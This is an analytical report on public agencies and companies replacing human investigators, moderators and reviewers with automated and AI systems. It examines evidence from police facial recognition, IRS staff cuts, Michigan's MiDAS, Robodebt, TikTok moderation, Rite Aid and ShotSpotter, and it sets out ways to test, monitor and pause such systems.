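The Metropolitan Police still rely mainly on people to identify suspects in recorded images. Between April 2024 and March 2025, the force received 17,760 images of unidentified suspects and identified 10,431 of them. Facial recognition software made 2,126 of the identifications, and people made the other 8,305, or about 80 per cent. Mike Neville, who founded the force's super-recogniser unit, obtained the figures through a freedom of information request. He asks why the force is putting money into technology rather than staff.

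Neville has an interest in the answer, but his figures show that the force depended heavily on human identification that year. They don't show how many of the 8,305 identifications the software could have made. Relying on the software alone would have reduced identifications by between zero, if it could have made all of them, and 80 per cent, if it could have made none. The true figure is probably somewhere in between, because officers sometimes recognise a person whose photograph is not in the database.

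The figures also don't separate identifications by super-recognisers from those by other people, such as a neighbourhood officer who recognises someone from an earlier arrest. They don't show how long each identification took or how many were correct. The identifications attributed to the software still required some human work, since the force's policy requires a trained user to judge the candidates.

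For a fair comparison, the force would give the same 1,000 images to the software and its trained users, and separately to the specialists. Suppose the software users identified 300 people and the specialists 400, including 200 people whom both groups identified. Without the specialists, the force would lose 200 correct identifications per 1,000 images, assuming investigators had confirmed them all. It could then compare that loss with the specialists' salaries.

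### Moving officers to other work

The government intends PoliceAI to save officers time on paperwork and digital evidence so that they can do other work. The National Police Chiefs' Council said in *AI centre for policing will help catch more criminals quicker* (2026) that it expected AI to do more than six million hours of work a year, "the equivalent of freeing up 3,000 officers". That is 2,000 hours per officer, or about 40 hours a week with almost no allowance for leave, training or sickness. At a more realistic 1,700 hours, the same saving would equal about 3,500 officers, so the conversion from hours to officers is cautious, but the estimate of six million hours is less certain.

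In *Policing minister on the launch of PoliceAI*, Jones promised at least six million hours "by the end of 2028", which could mean a running total. A ministerial answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Neighbourhood Policing* clarifies that the figure is an estimate of six million hours a year by 2028–29.

The expected savings come from disclosure, CCTV analysis, case files, crime recording, translation and transcription, according to Computer Weekly's *Home Office announces sweeping police technology plans* (2026). IBTimes UK's *PoliceAI* attributes the 3,000-officer figure to internal estimates of the time police spend on administration and processing, but doesn't describe the calculation.

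One part of the total is easier to check. The Home Office expects software that redacts audio and video to free one million hours a year if all 43 forces use it. *Police productivity* (2025), a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, gives the department's estimate as 11,000 working days a month, or about 1.06 million hours a year at eight hours a day. The Home Office factsheet *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) gives the saving as the equivalent of 550 full-time staff, which is also consistent.

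These figures agree, but they probably all come from the same estimate. *Creating a 60% efficiency boost for policing*, a government case study, describes a review that estimated that better use of redaction tools could save 60 per cent. If the million hours is based on that rate, forces must now spend about 1.8 million hours a year redacting recordings. A time study in a few forces could check this. Redaction would provide only about a sixth of the six million hours, and the launch announcement does not break down the rest.

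The NPCC reported earlier that a group of science and technology projects had saved 347,656 hours a year, and claimed that wider investment could free 15 million. The second figure is almost exactly 43 times the first, so the police chiefs seem to have multiplied by the number of forces. That assumes that each project took place in one force of average size and that no other force was already making the same saving. But forces vary greatly in size, and the Metropolitan Police alone employ more than a fifth of the officers in England and Wales. The six million figure may rest on a better calculation, which ministers should publish.

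#### Does the saved time reach other work?

Six million hours is about 41 hours a year for each of the roughly 147,000 officers in England and Wales, or 47 minutes a week. An officer who saves ten minutes on one form and five on another may finish the shift less rushed. The time is more useful in blocks, such as the two days a detective no longer has to spend redacting a recording.

Some claimed savings also include work that nobody would have done. Ministers cite a kidnapping case in which software reviewed 800 hours of footage in three hours. If detectives would have watched only the most promising 100 hours, the software saved them at most 97 hours, though it may also have found evidence they would have missed. New evidence is valuable, but it gives investigators more work. The factsheet lists new evidential leads as one use of the time saved, alongside frontline duties.

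The National Audit Office found that the Home Office had no agreed definition of police productivity and no standard way to measure it. The department reported that forces had saved £220 million between 2020–21 and 2024–25, but could provide details for only £25 million. An independent review in 2023 found that police could save 38 million hours over five years, but the auditors found limited progress towards that figure.

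More recent evidence has similar gaps. In a government letter to a member of the House of Lords, Katz (2026) put the saving from one transcription tool at an estimated 33,000 investigator hours, or about 16 officers for a year. That is useful if accurate, but a force would need to know what the investigators did with the time before counting it as extra policing.

Police employment rules may also defeat the plan. Forces cannot make officers redundant, and their funding depends partly on maintaining officer numbers, so when they need to save money they are more likely to cut civilian staff, such as analysts. They have already put more officers into civilian roles. For example, software could save an officer five hours a week on case files, but if the force cuts the analyst who searched phone records, the officer could spend those hours doing the analyst's work instead of patrolling.

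The Home Office (2026) promised in its police reform white paper to judge success by outcomes rather than officer numbers. If it also relaxed the funding conditions, chief constables could keep the analyst and leave a retiring officer's post unfilled.

The Home Office could use PoliceAI's pilots to measure how officers spend any time the tools save. Up to ten forces will take part, which leaves at least 33 for comparison. The Home Office surveyed how officers and staff spent their time in 2023 and could repeat the survey in both groups before and after the pilots. If desk work fell by two hours a week per officer in the pilot forces, patrol time rose by one hour, and the other forces did not change in the same way, ministers could claim one extra hour of patrol per officer each week.

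### Cutting staff at the US tax agency

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) lost about 40 per cent of its IT staff and 80 per cent of its executives in 2025, according to Government Executive's *IRS faces AI skills gaps after pushing tech talent out, watchdog finds* (2026). The losses were part of the Trump administration's effort to shrink the federal government. FedScoop's *IRS cuts may mean agency’s ‘AI efforts will not succeed,’ GAO says* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers an "AI boom" would at least partly make up for the losses.

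The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the IRS's use of AI in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The IRS had 126 active AI projects in June 2025, up from ten reported in 2022. Its main research and analytics unit had lost 63 people who spent some or all of their time on AI. The team that oversees AI across the IRS had lost more than three-quarters of its staff, including contractors. A separate technology team had lost half of its people, and the IRS paused or suspended support for ten of that team's 11 projects.

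The cuts affected the use of AI as well as its development. A model for choosing which tax returns to audit helps recover money only if staff do the audits. One official told the auditors that the IRS might not deploy such a model because the programme might no longer have those staff.

Officials also feared that fewer audits would mean less training data. The IRS audits suspicious returns to learn whether they were wrong, and it needs new examples when tax law changes and people respond. An agency that does a quarter as many audits doubles the margin of error around its estimated error rate. If the remaining auditors examine only the returns the model ranks highest, the agency also learns little about fraud the model misses.

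A year earlier, in *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), the IRS's inspector general (TIGTA) had urged the agency to use more of this information. The IRS agreed to two of the three recommendations, subject to staffing constraints.

GAO did not measure any fall in accuracy or revenue, and most of the departures it documented were of technical staff. Its report is therefore a warning about what the cuts could do rather than a test of replacing auditors with AI. However, it is strong evidence that the IRS had not identified which skills its AI work needed, and so could not have known which departures would do the most damage.

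#### An accuracy claim without a definition

The IRS's Automated Underreporter programme compares tax returns with the income that employers and banks report, and proposes more tax when the figures differ. In *IRS Criminal Investigation Returns Focus to Tax Fraud*, Slack-Jorgensen reports that Jared Koopman, the agency's head of criminal investigation, said AI had fully automated the programme and raised its accuracy from 92 to 98 per cent. Koopman said this gave employees more time for complex cases.

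Slack-Jorgensen's account, which relies on a report in Accounting Today, does not define accuracy. Koopman may have meant the share of records the software matches to the right taxpayer, or the share of notices that propose the right amount of tax. If he meant notices, wrong ones would fall from 80,000 to 20,000 per million. But full automation makes it easy to send more notices, and sending four times as many would bring the total number of wrong ones back to where it was.

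The claim also doesn't cover what happens when someone ignores a notice. The IRS can charge the extra tax after sending another letter and giving the person a chance to go to court. If an agency counts only successful challenges as errors, it will count a notice as correct when the recipient didn't understand it and so never challenged it.

### Michigan and Australia

Michigan's unemployment agency provides an example of the damage automated enforcement can do without human review. In October 2013, it introduced MiDAS, a system that compared claimants' statements with employers' records. When the two disagreed, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account the person had stopped using after finding work. If the claimant didn't answer within about ten days, the system could record a finding of fraud without anyone reviewing the case. The state then demanded the money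 back, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount.

Agency managers had removed the investigator from these decisions, and the agency reduced its staff by about a third around the same time. The managers expected the system to save money and catch more fraud. The number of fraud findings rose several times over, which looked like success while the error rate was unknown.

The state ended the fully automatic findings in 2015 and then reviewed them. About 93 per cent of the 22,427 cases that MiDAS had decided alone were wrong, as were about 44 per cent of another 31,206 cases in which staff had played some part. The two groups may have contained different kinds of case, so the gap doesn't measure exactly what the staff contributed. It does suggest that they prevented many errors, but that a weak check still left an intolerable number. Michigan refunded about $21 million and in 2022 agreed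 to pay another $20 million to settle a lawsuit.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, automated a flawed calculation. Benefit recipients reported their income every fortnight, but the tax office held only annual totals, so the scheme divided each total evenly across the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for six months without pay would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights on benefits. The government asked the person to disprove the resulting debt.

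Staff at the Department of Human Services used to investigate these discrepancies themselves, often by asking employers for payroll records. The department proposed automating the work, and ministers approved it in 2015 on the promise of more than A$1 billion in savings. Government lawyers had already advised that averaging income in this way was inconsistent with the law.

In 2017, the department acknowledged that about a fifth of the people it contacted owed nothing, a figure that left out anyone who had paid a false debt without challenging it. Ministers argued that this result showed the process was working, because the letters only asked for information. A court later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million. The government agreed to refund the money and pay A$112 million in compensation, and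 in September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

Experienced investigators could have stopped Robodebt earlier if managers had listened. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned senior officials in 2017 that the department was raising debts people did not owe. She knew the old checks, so she could see what was missing. An accuracy test would have revealed the false debts only if it had compared them with payslips.

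### When there are too few people to check

In October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because staff cuts had left the department without the resources (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). He wanted AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, to do the work and report back.

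Rojas was talking about IT, not about deciding who had broken the law. He would also give the agents minimal privileges and monitor the network continuously. Those limits could stop a faulty program from damaging other systems, but they wouldn't protect a farmer from a wrong accusation of fraud, because the program would be allowed to make accusations. His argument is also about what the department can afford, not whether the software is accurate. An agency that can't afford to check its alerts could equally choose to raise fewer of them.

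At the same event, Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, argued for human involvement, saying that whoever hands over control is still responsible for the consequences.

Medicare, the American health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, shows how a small staff can still make the important decisions. About 500 people at the federal agency that runs it are responsible for reviewing four to five million claims a day, according to FedScoop's *With AI assist, CMS has ‘longer leash’ to fight fraud now*. Split equally, that would leave each person about three seconds per claim, so a system running about 250 models a day picks out the riskiest claims and staff decide whether to stop payment.

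The number of staff limits how many alerts the system can usefully raise. If each of the 500 staff could examine 20 claims a day, together they would examine 10,000, or about 0.2 per cent of the total. Any alerts beyond that would only lengthen the queue.

Lawyers, investigators and other staff meet for three hours twice a week to discuss the riskiest cases. Jeneen Iwugo, who leads the anti-fraud centre, says these meetings saved almost $2 billion in less than a year. That is the agency's own figure, and an auditor checking it would have to subtract any payments that providers later proved were legitimate. If the figure is even roughly right, this staff time should be among the last that Medicare cuts.

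### TikTok's moderators

Companies can replace enforcement staff more quickly than governments can. In August 2025, TikTok told its trust and safety staff in London, who enforce its rules on what people may post, that it planned to cut hundreds of jobs, which unions put at more than 400. TikTok planned to move some of the work to other European offices and outside contractors, and to have AI do more of it. Moderators in Berlin had gone on strike in July over a similar plan affecting about 150 people.

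TikTok said it was concentrating its operations in fewer places and using better technology. It added that automated systems already made more than 85 per cent of its removals of rule-breaking content. The Communication Workers Union replied that the company was replacing people with hastily developed and immature AI. It also objected to the timing, because London staff were about to vote on union recognition. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons technology committee, asked TikTok for evidence that the cuts would not make users less safe and complained that its answer contained no credible data.

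The 85 per cent figure can't settle the argument, because it measures only the share of removals made by software. Suppose software removes 85 harmful videos and moderators remove 15 that it missed. If the company dismisses the moderators and those 15 videos stay up, the automated share rises to 100 per cent even though the service is worse.

TikTok could produce better evidence by having independent reviewers judge a random sample of posts from before and after the cuts, including posts that stayed up. The European Union already requires platforms to publish indicators of their automated systems' accuracy, which could help in assessing the Berlin case. Those figures would need to be broken down by language, because a system that works well in English may miss threats in a language that is less common in its training data.

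### The evidence for a cut

An organisation that wants to cut investigators should first measure how the system performs without them. It can do this by shadow running the system on a random sample of cases. Even a small sample can reveal a very high error rate. If Michigan had checked 20 randomly chosen cases that MiDAS decided alone, it would probably have found about 19 errors.

A larger sample is needed to rule out smaller problems, and the measure has to include offences the system misses. The people affected also need a check that doesn't depend on their replying to a letter. In fraud cases, investigators could phone a random sample of those who never replied and get their payslips.

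An agency needs to calculate separately how many staff it needs to cover surges and outages, because the average workload doesn't show either. In the benefit agency example, suppose a new scam produces 300 extra confirmed cases in one month, which take another 6,300 hours of investigations and appeals. The agency would clear that backlog in about nine months if it had 5 per cent more staff than it normally needs, or in just over two months if it had 20 per cent more. Reviewers get no alerts during an outage, so the agency also has to know which cases people can find without the system, and how many.

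The Metropolitan Police had a surge of this kind after the London riots of August 2011. IFSEC Global (2018) reported that officers identified 609 suspects from tens of thousands of hours of CCTV footage, and that one officer, Gary Collins, identified 180 of them. A force that cuts a tenth of its identification staff could therefore lose far more than a tenth of its identifications if an officer like Collins leaves. Before choosing which posts to cut, it should find out who solves the cases that software and other officers can't.

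Investigators who stay need practice at finding offences without alerts, because those who see only alerts will gradually lose that ability. An agency could reserve 5 per cent of its cases for investigators to choose themselves or draw at random. The random cases would also supply training data on returns or claims that the model ranks as safe, data the IRS risks losing.

The organisation must also be able to hire people back. The IRS rehired some of the AI staff it had dismissed, but others had found new jobs, and a hiring freeze prevented it from replacing them. British police forces already struggle to recruit digital specialists because private companies compete for them. A credible plan would set money aside for the posts, name who can release it and state the error rate or backlog that would trigger hiring.

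Commonwealth Bank of Australia could reverse a mistaken decision to cut jobs because it discovered the mistake quickly. In July 2025, it announced 45 job cuts in customer service, saying an automated voice system had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union said calls were rising and the bank was offering overtime to cope. In August, the bank admitted its error and offered the staff their jobs back. A bank could make the same mistake with a fraud team, whose backlog would be harder to see than a queue of callers.

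An agency can reduce these risks by reassigning investigators before it cuts any posts. It could choose half of its offices at random, give some of their investigators other work for six months, and compare errors, missed cases and backlogs with those in the remaining offices. If the results were bad, the investigators could return to their old jobs the following week.

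## Monitoring, pausing and withdrawing a system in use

A system that passed its tests can start making more mistakes after launch when the supplier updates the software, the watchlist grows or offenders change their methods. An organisation has to keep the records needed to notice this and give someone the authority to stop the system.

### What to record

For every alert, a police force should record the similarity score, the software version, the threshold, the length of the watchlist, the reviewer's decision, and what officers did and found. It should also record which arrests came from an alert. Suffolk police reported four arrests across three live facial recognition operations in August 2026, but two of those arrests were at a deployment that produced no alerts, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape*. Biometric Update's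 *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition* reported that the national police inspectorate has suggested that forces do not collect the data needed to judge how well facial recognition helps investigations.

A force should compare false alerts between ethnic groups, but the numbers are often small. The Metropolitan Police counted ten false alerts in the year to September 2025, and eight were on Black people, according to its annual report. Even if 40 per cent of the people passing the cameras were Black, which is far above their share of London's population, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten only about once in 80 times.

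The watchlist may also contribute to unequal errors. The software is most likely to mistake a Black passer-by for a Black person on the list, so a list with a disproportionate number of Black people will produce more false alerts on Black passers-by even if the software treats all faces alike. The regulator, the ICO, therefore tells forces to test routinely for bias from the watchlist as well as from the software (*Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use*, 2026). Essex Police do not routinely collect demographic data on their watchlists, because they choose people using crime data and intelligence, not personal characteristics. But the force still needs demographic data to find out whether the list leads to unequal errors.

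A force can track missed targets by sending planted subjects, such as staff volunteers, past the cameras at each deployment. Ten people each walking past ten times at each of 22 deployments would provide 2,200 walks, enough to estimate a TPIR of 50 per cent to within about two percentage points if the walks were independent. The walks won't be fully independent, because software tends to succeed or fail repeatedly on the same face. The force would learn more from many people who each walk past a few times.

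An agency that looks for fraud can investigate a sample of the claims its model did not flag. In the earlier benefit agency example, the new model misses 400 frauds among 99,000 unflagged claims a month. A random sample of 500 would contain about two of them. If the number of missed frauds doubled, the sample would contain about four, and the agency could not tell whether the increase was due to chance. In a sample of 5,000, the number would rise from about 20 to about 40, which is a clear difference, but investigating that many claims takes ten times as much work. The agency can reduce the work by sampling more heavily just below the threshold, where missed frauds are probably most common, and adjusting its estimate to allow for this.

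The number of successful appeals is the minimum number of errors. If an agency fines 1,000 people, 50 appeal and 25 win, at least 2.5 per cent of the fines were wrong. To learn about the 950 fines that nobody appealed, the agency has to recheck some of them itself.

Limits on errors should also allow for chance. A police force that expects one false alert a month will get four or more by chance in about one month out of 50. Four would therefore be a sensible point to stop deployments and look for a cause. A limit of two would interrupt deployments in about one month out of four, even if nothing had gone wrong.

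### When a change needs a new test

Test results apply to one version of the software, at one threshold, with one kind of watchlist and camera. Changing any of these can make the results out of date, but some changes are much easier to check than others.

| Change | Cheapest adequate check |
|---|---|
| Longer watchlist with the same kind of images | Scale up the false alert rate from the last test |
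| Different threshold | Recount the last test's results, if the testers kept every score |
| New software version | Run the new version on the old test footage, then on planted subjects |
| New kind of image, such as family photographs | Test with images of that kind |
| New cameras or a darker location | Send planted subjects past the cameras there |

Because an update can change every score, contracts should require the supplier to announce each update and let the police keep the old version until they have tested the new one. A force that doesn't record the date of an update will average the results of both versions, which could hide a fault in the newer one.

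### The pause in Essex

Essex Police began using live facial recognition regularly in August 2024. University of Cambridge researchers studied the system between January and June 2025 while deployments continued. The force's list of deployments shows the 77th on 26 August 2025 and no more until 2026.

The force paused because the Cambridge researchers had reported that the system identified Black people on the watchlist more often than others. The force says it paused while it investigated the findings and waited for the National Physical Laboratory's study, which arrived three months later.

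Some later accounts give other dates and causes. In July 2026, Biometric Update reported that the force had paused in August 2025 for an ICO audit, and in another article it dated the pause to March 2026. The public learned of the pause in March 2026, but the ICO has written that the force paused before the audit, which took place in November 2025. The pause must therefore have begun between 26 August and November 2025, and the audit can't have caused it. When Computer Weekly asked the force whether criticism of its equality impact assessment had contributed, a spokesperson pointed to the possible bias found in the first study.

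The ICO published its audit on 17 March 2026, more than six months after the last deployment. Before then, the Home Office held its consultation on a new facial recognition law and announced plans for more camera vans. Members of the public who responded to the consultation had no way of knowing that a force had stopped using the technology over possible bias. Essex Police had consulted the police chiefs' lead on facial recognition, who therefore knew about the findings. A force that announces its deployments in advance could also announce a pause.

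When the laboratory's results arrived, Taylor, the scientific adviser, supported keeping the threshold between 50 and 55, and the Essex Data Ethics Committee advised the force to use both studies without favouring either. The force says it adopted the committee's recommendations and revised its policies. It resumed deployments in April 2026.

The threshold was still 55, the setting at which the Cambridge researchers had found the gap, so any narrowing of the gap would have to come from the software. Corsight says it has reduced the gap, but the force did not mention a second trial with actors to check this when it explained its decision.

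Essex Police promise to keep reviewing correct alerts and their outcomes for signs of unfairness. They also say their past records show no disparity between groups after an alert, an intervention or an arrest. But the problem that led to the pause can't be found in those records, because they leave out the people the system missed. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white wanted people walk past the cameras, and the system identifies 60 of the Black people and 50 of the white people, a gap like the one in the Cambridge trial. If officers arrest 40 per cent of those identified in each group, the outcomes of the alerts look equal, even though the police have arrested 24 of the 100 wanted Black people and only 20 of the 100 white people. The force would need planted subjects to see the difference.

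The campaign group Big Brother Watch said the pause confirmed the warnings it had given almost a year earlier, and accused the force of having "deployed a system they had not even tested". The force had spent two days testing the software on its own officers before the first deployment, but such a small test was unlikely to reveal bias. The group also said that 2.5 million people had had their faces scanned. That must be the number of scans, because fewer than two million people live in the force's area.

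Essex Police replied that they had commissioned both studies to meet their equality duty, and had paused because the first indicated possible bias. They deserve some credit for acting on an unwelcome result. But the software was already scanning the public when they commissioned independent tests, and the court in *Bridges* had ruled four years before the first deployment that forces must make reasonable inquiries about bias.

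The record of 22 deployments without a false match since the restart comes from *AI Is Transforming Frontline Policing Across the UK* (2026), a press release by the supplier, Corsight AI. It also reports 143 interventions and 57 arrests. The totals on the force's website make these figures plausible but don't confirm them, because they cover only sixteen deployments. Corsight also claims that the interventions would not have been feasible with the previous methods, but describes no comparison to support this. Nor does Corsight explain what happened in the 86 interventions that did not end in arrest. Some may have been useful checks on people under court orders, and the force should record how many.

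### The national database that stayed in use

The software that searches the Police National Database for faces had a more serious fault than the one suspected in Essex, but the police kept using it. Its Cognitec algorithm dated from 2020, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations*. In December 2025, the Home Office published the National Physical Laboratory's test of it, *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025).

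The laboratory searched about 180,000 images for people who were in them and people who were not. In this test, the false positive rate is the share of searches for people who were not in the images that still returned a match.

| Threshold | Correct identifications | False positives, everyone | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
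| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |

Testing only at the strictest setting would have shown no false positives in any group. At a threshold of 0.80, about one in ten searches for a Black woman who was not in the database wrongly returned someone else. The false positive rate also differed by age, at 5.2 per cent for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1 per cent for those over 41. A change of threshold can therefore require a new check for bias even when the software stays the same.

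When police search for someone they haven't identified, a false match harms the person the software returns from the database, not the person in the search image. The two usually belong to the same demographic group. The laboratory estimated who would be affected if the people police searched for had the same mix of ethnicity and sex as the people they arrested. Black women would be about 1 per cent of the people searched for but 9 per cent of the wrong top matches at a threshold of 0.70. White men would be 69 per cent of the people searched for and 29 per cent of the wrong top matches. The laboratory also notes that whom the police search for can affect this balance more than the algorithm does.

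Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* quotes the Home Office as saying that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly return people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". This is consistent with the laboratory's results, in which the differences between groups depended on the threshold, but police forces had lobbied to keep settings at which the bias occurred.

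The ICO learned about the bias only in the week before it responded publicly on 5 December. Emily Keaney, its deputy commissioner, said in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointing that nobody had told the ICO earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police. The police and crime commissioners' association also wanted more engagement, according to Biometric Update's *UK oversight bodies seek clarity on facial recognition bias, cooperation on governance*.

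The ICO's *Facial recognition in policing* lists the interim measures as staff training, reports to oversight bodies and equality impact assessments. Training may help reviewers reject more wrong matches, but none of these measures reduces the number that the software returns. Raising the threshold would reduce that number. In the laboratory test, raising it from 0.80 to 0.85 removed more than 90% of the false positives and lowered the rate of correct identifications by only 1.6 percentage points. The loss would probably be larger in real investigations, because the test used clear photographs and blurred CCTV images produce lower scores.

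The Home Office said in December 2025 that it had bought a replacement algorithm and would begin operational testing early in 2026. In August 2026 the ICO still described the replacement as planned and gave no date. The ICO is monitoring cases in which wrong matches have harmed people, and says it may take further action.

Essex Police could stop sending out vans and return to their older methods. Police forces have no equally quick substitute for the national database, so if they had stopped searching it, they would have lost many leads, including correct ones. A system this hard to switch off needs frequent tests and a replacement that is ready before anyone finds a fault.

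### What the regulator's audits found

The ICO audited five police forces with their consent: Essex, Leicestershire, West Yorkshire, Greater Manchester, and South Wales and Gwent, which share an audit and are counted as one. It made 107 recommendations, and the forces accepted 93 in full and 14 in part. They generally did better on live facial recognition than on retrospective searches, although public debate has mostly been about the live cameras.

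The ICO said forces urgently needed to provide clear senior oversight and training, keep proper records of personal data, make sure images for retrospective searches came from appropriate sources and were not kept too long, and check their systems for accuracy and bias. Greater Manchester Police had no policy for facial searches of the Police National Database and had not defined who was responsible for what. The ICO gave the force only "limited" assurance for retrospective searches, meaning it had limited confidence that the force complied with data protection law.

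These ratings are a poor guide to whether the software works. Essex Police received "reasonable" assurance for live facial recognition while its deployments were on hold over possible bias. Biometric Update reported that the auditors were assessing how the force handled personal data and managed risks, and that the force had referred the bias issue to its internal working group and strategic board. When the ICO (2025) published the first audit in the series, it said the result was not approval for all forces to use the technology.

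An audit of the Metropolitan Police followed in November 2026, with 11 recommendations on live facial recognition and 18 on retrospective searches. The three urgent recommendations all concerned retrospective searches. The auditors could not confirm that investigators were deleting search images on time. They also found that the force did not record who had completed its live facial recognition training, which makes it harder to investigate whether a bad decision resulted from poor training.

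Sometimes a police force doesn't know that its staff are using a system it should monitor. Between March 2023 and September 2024, Metropolitan Police staff used a retail crime platform that the force had never formally approved. About 375 accounts were active, and between January and September 2024 staff uploaded information about 179 people, including three children, to help identify suspected shoplifters. The force suspended the platform in September 2024 and brought it back in January 2026 with a contract, training and a data protection impact assessment. The Information Commissioner's Office still issued a reprimand and an enforcement notice in September 2026 because the force had not fixed its wider controls on outside technology. Under the notice, the force must regularly test whether its new controls work.

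### Rite Aid's missing records

In December 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition without reasonable safeguards in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020. The system compared customers with images of people staff suspected of theft or other trouble, and sent alerts to employees' phones. Many of the images were poor quality. The FTC said employees acting on false alerts followed customers, ordered them to leave, accused them in front of others and called the police. In one case, staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

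According to the FTC, Rite Aid did not test the system's accuracy before using it or ask its suppliers about their tests. After launch, it did not regularly check accuracy and had no procedure for tracking how many alerts were false or what employees did about them. A single image set off more than 900 alerts in five days, in over 130 shops from New York to Seattle. Rite Aid could have found that fault by counting the alerts from each image every day, without identifying any customers. The FTC also found that false alerts were more likely in shops in mainly Black and Asian areas.

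Rite Aid denied the allegations and said they concerned a pilot that it had run in a limited number of shops and ended more than three years earlier. It nevertheless agreed to a settlement that barred it for five years from using facial recognition for security and required it to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them.

The settlement set conditions for any future use of such a system. Rite Aid would have to assess the risks to customers, test accuracy before launch in conditions like those in its shops, and repeat the tests at least once a year. It would also have to train its staff, tell people when it added them to a watchlist or acted against them because of an alert, and investigate their complaints. If it could not control the risks, it would have to stop using the system. Nobody will see how well these conditions work at Rite Aid, because the company closed its last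 shops in October 2025. Another retailer could still copy the conditions into its own policy before buying a system.

### Chicago's gunshot sensors

Chicago withdrew ShotSpotter, a gunfire detection system, after a critical audit, though the audit did not establish how accurate the system was. ShotSpotter's software picks out possible shots in recordings from microphones on buildings and lampposts. Employees of the supplier, now called SoundThinking, then listen to the recordings, and the police receive an alert with a location. In 2018 Chicago signed a three-year contract worth $33 million, which it later extended.

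The city's Office of Inspector General examined 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021. Police recorded evidence of a gun crime after 4,556 of them (9.1 per cent) and linked 1,056 (2.1 per cent) to a stop of a particular person. The inspectors also found that some officers stopped people partly because alerts were frequent in the area, so an alert could affect residents who had been nowhere near the sound.

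The company claimed an accuracy of 97 per cent, but that figure depended on police customers reporting the system's mistakes. An officer who arrives and finds nothing usually can't tell whether someone set off a firework or fired a gun and drove away. The company then counts the alert as correct because there is no clear mistake to report, while the inspectors count it as an alert without evidence, even if someone did fire a gun. The true precision could be anywhere in a very wide range. The city could have narrowed that range by firing blanks and setting off fireworks at known times and places, just as police test a camera by sending planted subjects past it.

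Larry Snelling, the police superintendent, and many city council members wanted to keep the sensors. They argued that residents often don't call the police when they hear shots, so an alert may be the only thing that brings help to someone who is bleeding. Saving a few lives could justify thousands of journeys on which officers find nothing, and the inspectors' 9.1 per cent doesn't measure lives saved. The criminologist Eric Piza and colleagues studied gunshot sensors in Chicago and Kansas City and found that the sensors helped police recover evidence but did not reduce shootings.

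Brandon Johnson promised to end Chicago's contract for the sensors when he ran for mayor in 2023. They were switched off on 22 September 2024, a few days after the council voted 33 to 14 to let the superintendent keep them. Shootings in Chicago fell in 2025, but they also fell in many other American cities, so the drop is weak evidence of what effect the sensors had.

Chicago could have learned more by withdrawing ShotSpotter in stages. The system covered 12 police districts. The city could have switched off the sensors in six of them, chosen at random, and waited six months before switching off the rest. It could then have compared how quickly officers reached people with gunshot wounds in the two groups of districts, and how many of those people survived.
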